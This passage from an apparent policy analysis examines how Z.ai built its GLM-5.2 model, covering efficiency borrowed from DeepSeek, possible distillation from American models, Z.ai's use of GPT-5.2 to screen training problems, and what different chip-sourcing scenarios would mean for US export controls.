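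Z.ai saved on experiments as well as on training. DeepSeek had used 944 billion tokens to convert one of its own models to sparse attention, while Z.ai found that about 20 billion were enough for the main part of the conversion. Z.ai also had to fix its compressed attention, which at first did worse than ordinary attention with Z.ai's training method, scoring 48.9 against 53.3 on a set of reasoning problems. Changing how the method updated each attention head raised the score to 51.8. Z.ai's engineers therefore deserve some of the credit, but they started from work that another lab had paid for.

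DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses the compressed attention, on Nvidia H800s. So even if Z.ai built GLM-5.2 without American chips, it benefited from what DeepSeek had learned by using them.

Some critics say that the controls made Chinese labs efficient by forcing them to economise, and they are probably partly right. ChinaTechNews reports that Bloomberg Intelligence draws a similar contrast between American labs, which rely on plentiful Nvidia chips, and Chinese labs, which take a leaner approach. But American labs can also read DeepSeek's papers and apply the same methods to many more chips, so efficiency closes the gap only while American labs neglect it.

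### Learning from American models' outputs

A developer can also save computing power by distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers and training its own model to imitate them. The stronger model's developer has already done the part that takes the most computing power, finding out what a good answer looks like. American companies generally forbid customers from using their models' output this way.

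Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US federal agencies have accused six Chinese AI companies of training on American models, though analysts told her that copying wasn't the only explanation for China's progress. In February 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, but it didn't name Z.ai. Z.ai could easily be one of the six companies the agencies accused, but an accusation against it wouldn't show how much Claude or GPT contributed to GLM-5.2 in particular.

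Z.ai itself has disclosed one use of American models. *GLM-5* describes how the team chose mathematics and science problems for reinforcement learning. The team kept problems that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that "stronger teacher models", such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, could solve.

The "teacher" here, GPT-5.2, is used to check training problems, whereas in distillation the teacher is the model being copied. Suppose GLM-4.7 fails a physics problem every time. The problem may be hard, or the answer in the database may be wrong, in which case GLM-5 would learn nothing useful from it. If GPT-5.2 reaches the listed answer, the problem is probably sound, and the team keeps it. GLM-5 then makes its own attempts, and software marks each one right or wrong. As the report describes it, GLM-5 never sees how GPT-5.2 solved the problem, and the American model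 contributes only a yes or no for each problem.

Using stronger models to check thousands of difficult problems still helped Z.ai, because experts would have taken a long time to do it by hand and Z.ai's own models weren't good enough to do it automatically. It may also have broken OpenAI's terms, which forbid using output to develop competing models. But this is much less help than Z.ai would have got from copying millions of answers.

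The same report also uses "distillation" for a step that involves no American model, in which GLM-5 learns from earlier versions of itself so that it doesn't forget skills from previous stages. The team says it filtered AI-generated text out of the mathematics and science documents used in pre-training. However, mid-training included synthetic records of agents at work, and the description of that stage doesn't identify the model that wrote them. If Z.ai did copy American models on a large scale, the output of those models would most likely be in these records or in the worked examples used in post-training.

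Distillation might help explain why Chinese models do better on some tests than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a reason for Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks. American companies block many requests for attack code, so there would be fewer good answers to copy. GLM-5.2 is also weak in this area, scoring about half as high as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. But it is also far behind on PortBench, which tests ordinary programming that no company blocks, so distillation can't be the whole explanation.

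Chip controls can't stop distillation directly, because a developer needs only an internet connection to collect another model's answers. If much of GLM-5.2's ability did come from American models, the case would be better evidence of how well American companies guard their services than of how well the chip controls work. Z.ai's progress would also have depended partly on American labs staying ahead.

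### What each answer about the hardware would mean for policy

The US's reasons to change its rules would depend on how Z.ai got its computing power. If Z.ai used only Ascend chips, no rule on selling or renting Nvidia chips could have stopped it from training GLM-5.2. Washington could still restrict the foreign dies, memory and machines that Huawei and its manufacturer need to make Ascend chips. Sacks and Huang would take this case as a reason to sell China more chips and win customers back. Defenders of the controls would reply that Z.ai would use the Nvidia chips alongside its Ascends.

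If Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on Nvidia chips that it or a cloud company had obtained lawfully, the controls didn't fail in this case, because they never applied to those chips. The chips would most likely be H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold before the US restricted them, and nobody can undo those sales now. A new rule on cloud rental could restrict Chinese companies' use of data centres in Malaysia or Singapore, but the US has little power over servers already in Beijing.

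If GLM-5.2 was trained on smuggled chips, that would suggest a problem with enforcement. Tighter performance limits would do little good, since the sales would already be illegal, and might make smuggling more profitable. More inspectors would help, as would chips that can report which country they are in.

A mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips is harder to interpret because the shares matter. If Z.ai did 95 percent of the computing on Nvidia chips and a little post-training on Ascends, the case would be nearly the same as if it had used only Nvidia chips. An even split would suggest that the controls had made Nvidia chips scarce enough for Z.ai to put up with using two systems.

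The rules on memory and equipment matter however Z.ai trained the model, because it is moving more of its customers' traffic to Chinese chips and those rules affect how many it can get.

| How Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 | Rules on chip sales | Cloud rental | Enforcement | Memory and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ascend chips only** | They didn't stop this model. Critics gain an argument for selling more Nvidia chips, but sales would also add to China's computing power. | Closing the rental gap would have made no difference. | Nvidia smuggling is irrelevant. Stopping Huawei from getting foreign dies through other companies matters a good deal. | These become the main way to limit Chinese AI computing. |
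| **Nvidia chips, lawfully obtained** | The limits of 2022 and 2023 let through chips that were good enough. Later limits should have more effect as old chips wear out. | This is the largest remaining gap if Z.ai rented abroad. US rules can do little about chips already in China. | There was no violation to catch. | The case gives no new reason to change them. |
| **Nvidia chips, unlawfully obtained** | The limits were strict enough, but someone evaded them. Stricter ones would do little. | Cloud companies may need to check where their chips came from and who is using them. | This is the main weakness. The US would need more inspections and better ways to trace chips. | Smugglers could use similar routes for memory and machine parts. |
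| **A mixture of Nvidia and Ascend** | Scarcity probably pushed Z.ai towards Ascend. Looser sales rules would relieve a real shortage. | This matters in proportion to the share of the work done on rented Nvidia chips. | This matters if any of the Nvidia chips were smuggled. | These limit how far Ascend chips can make up for missing Nvidia ones. |
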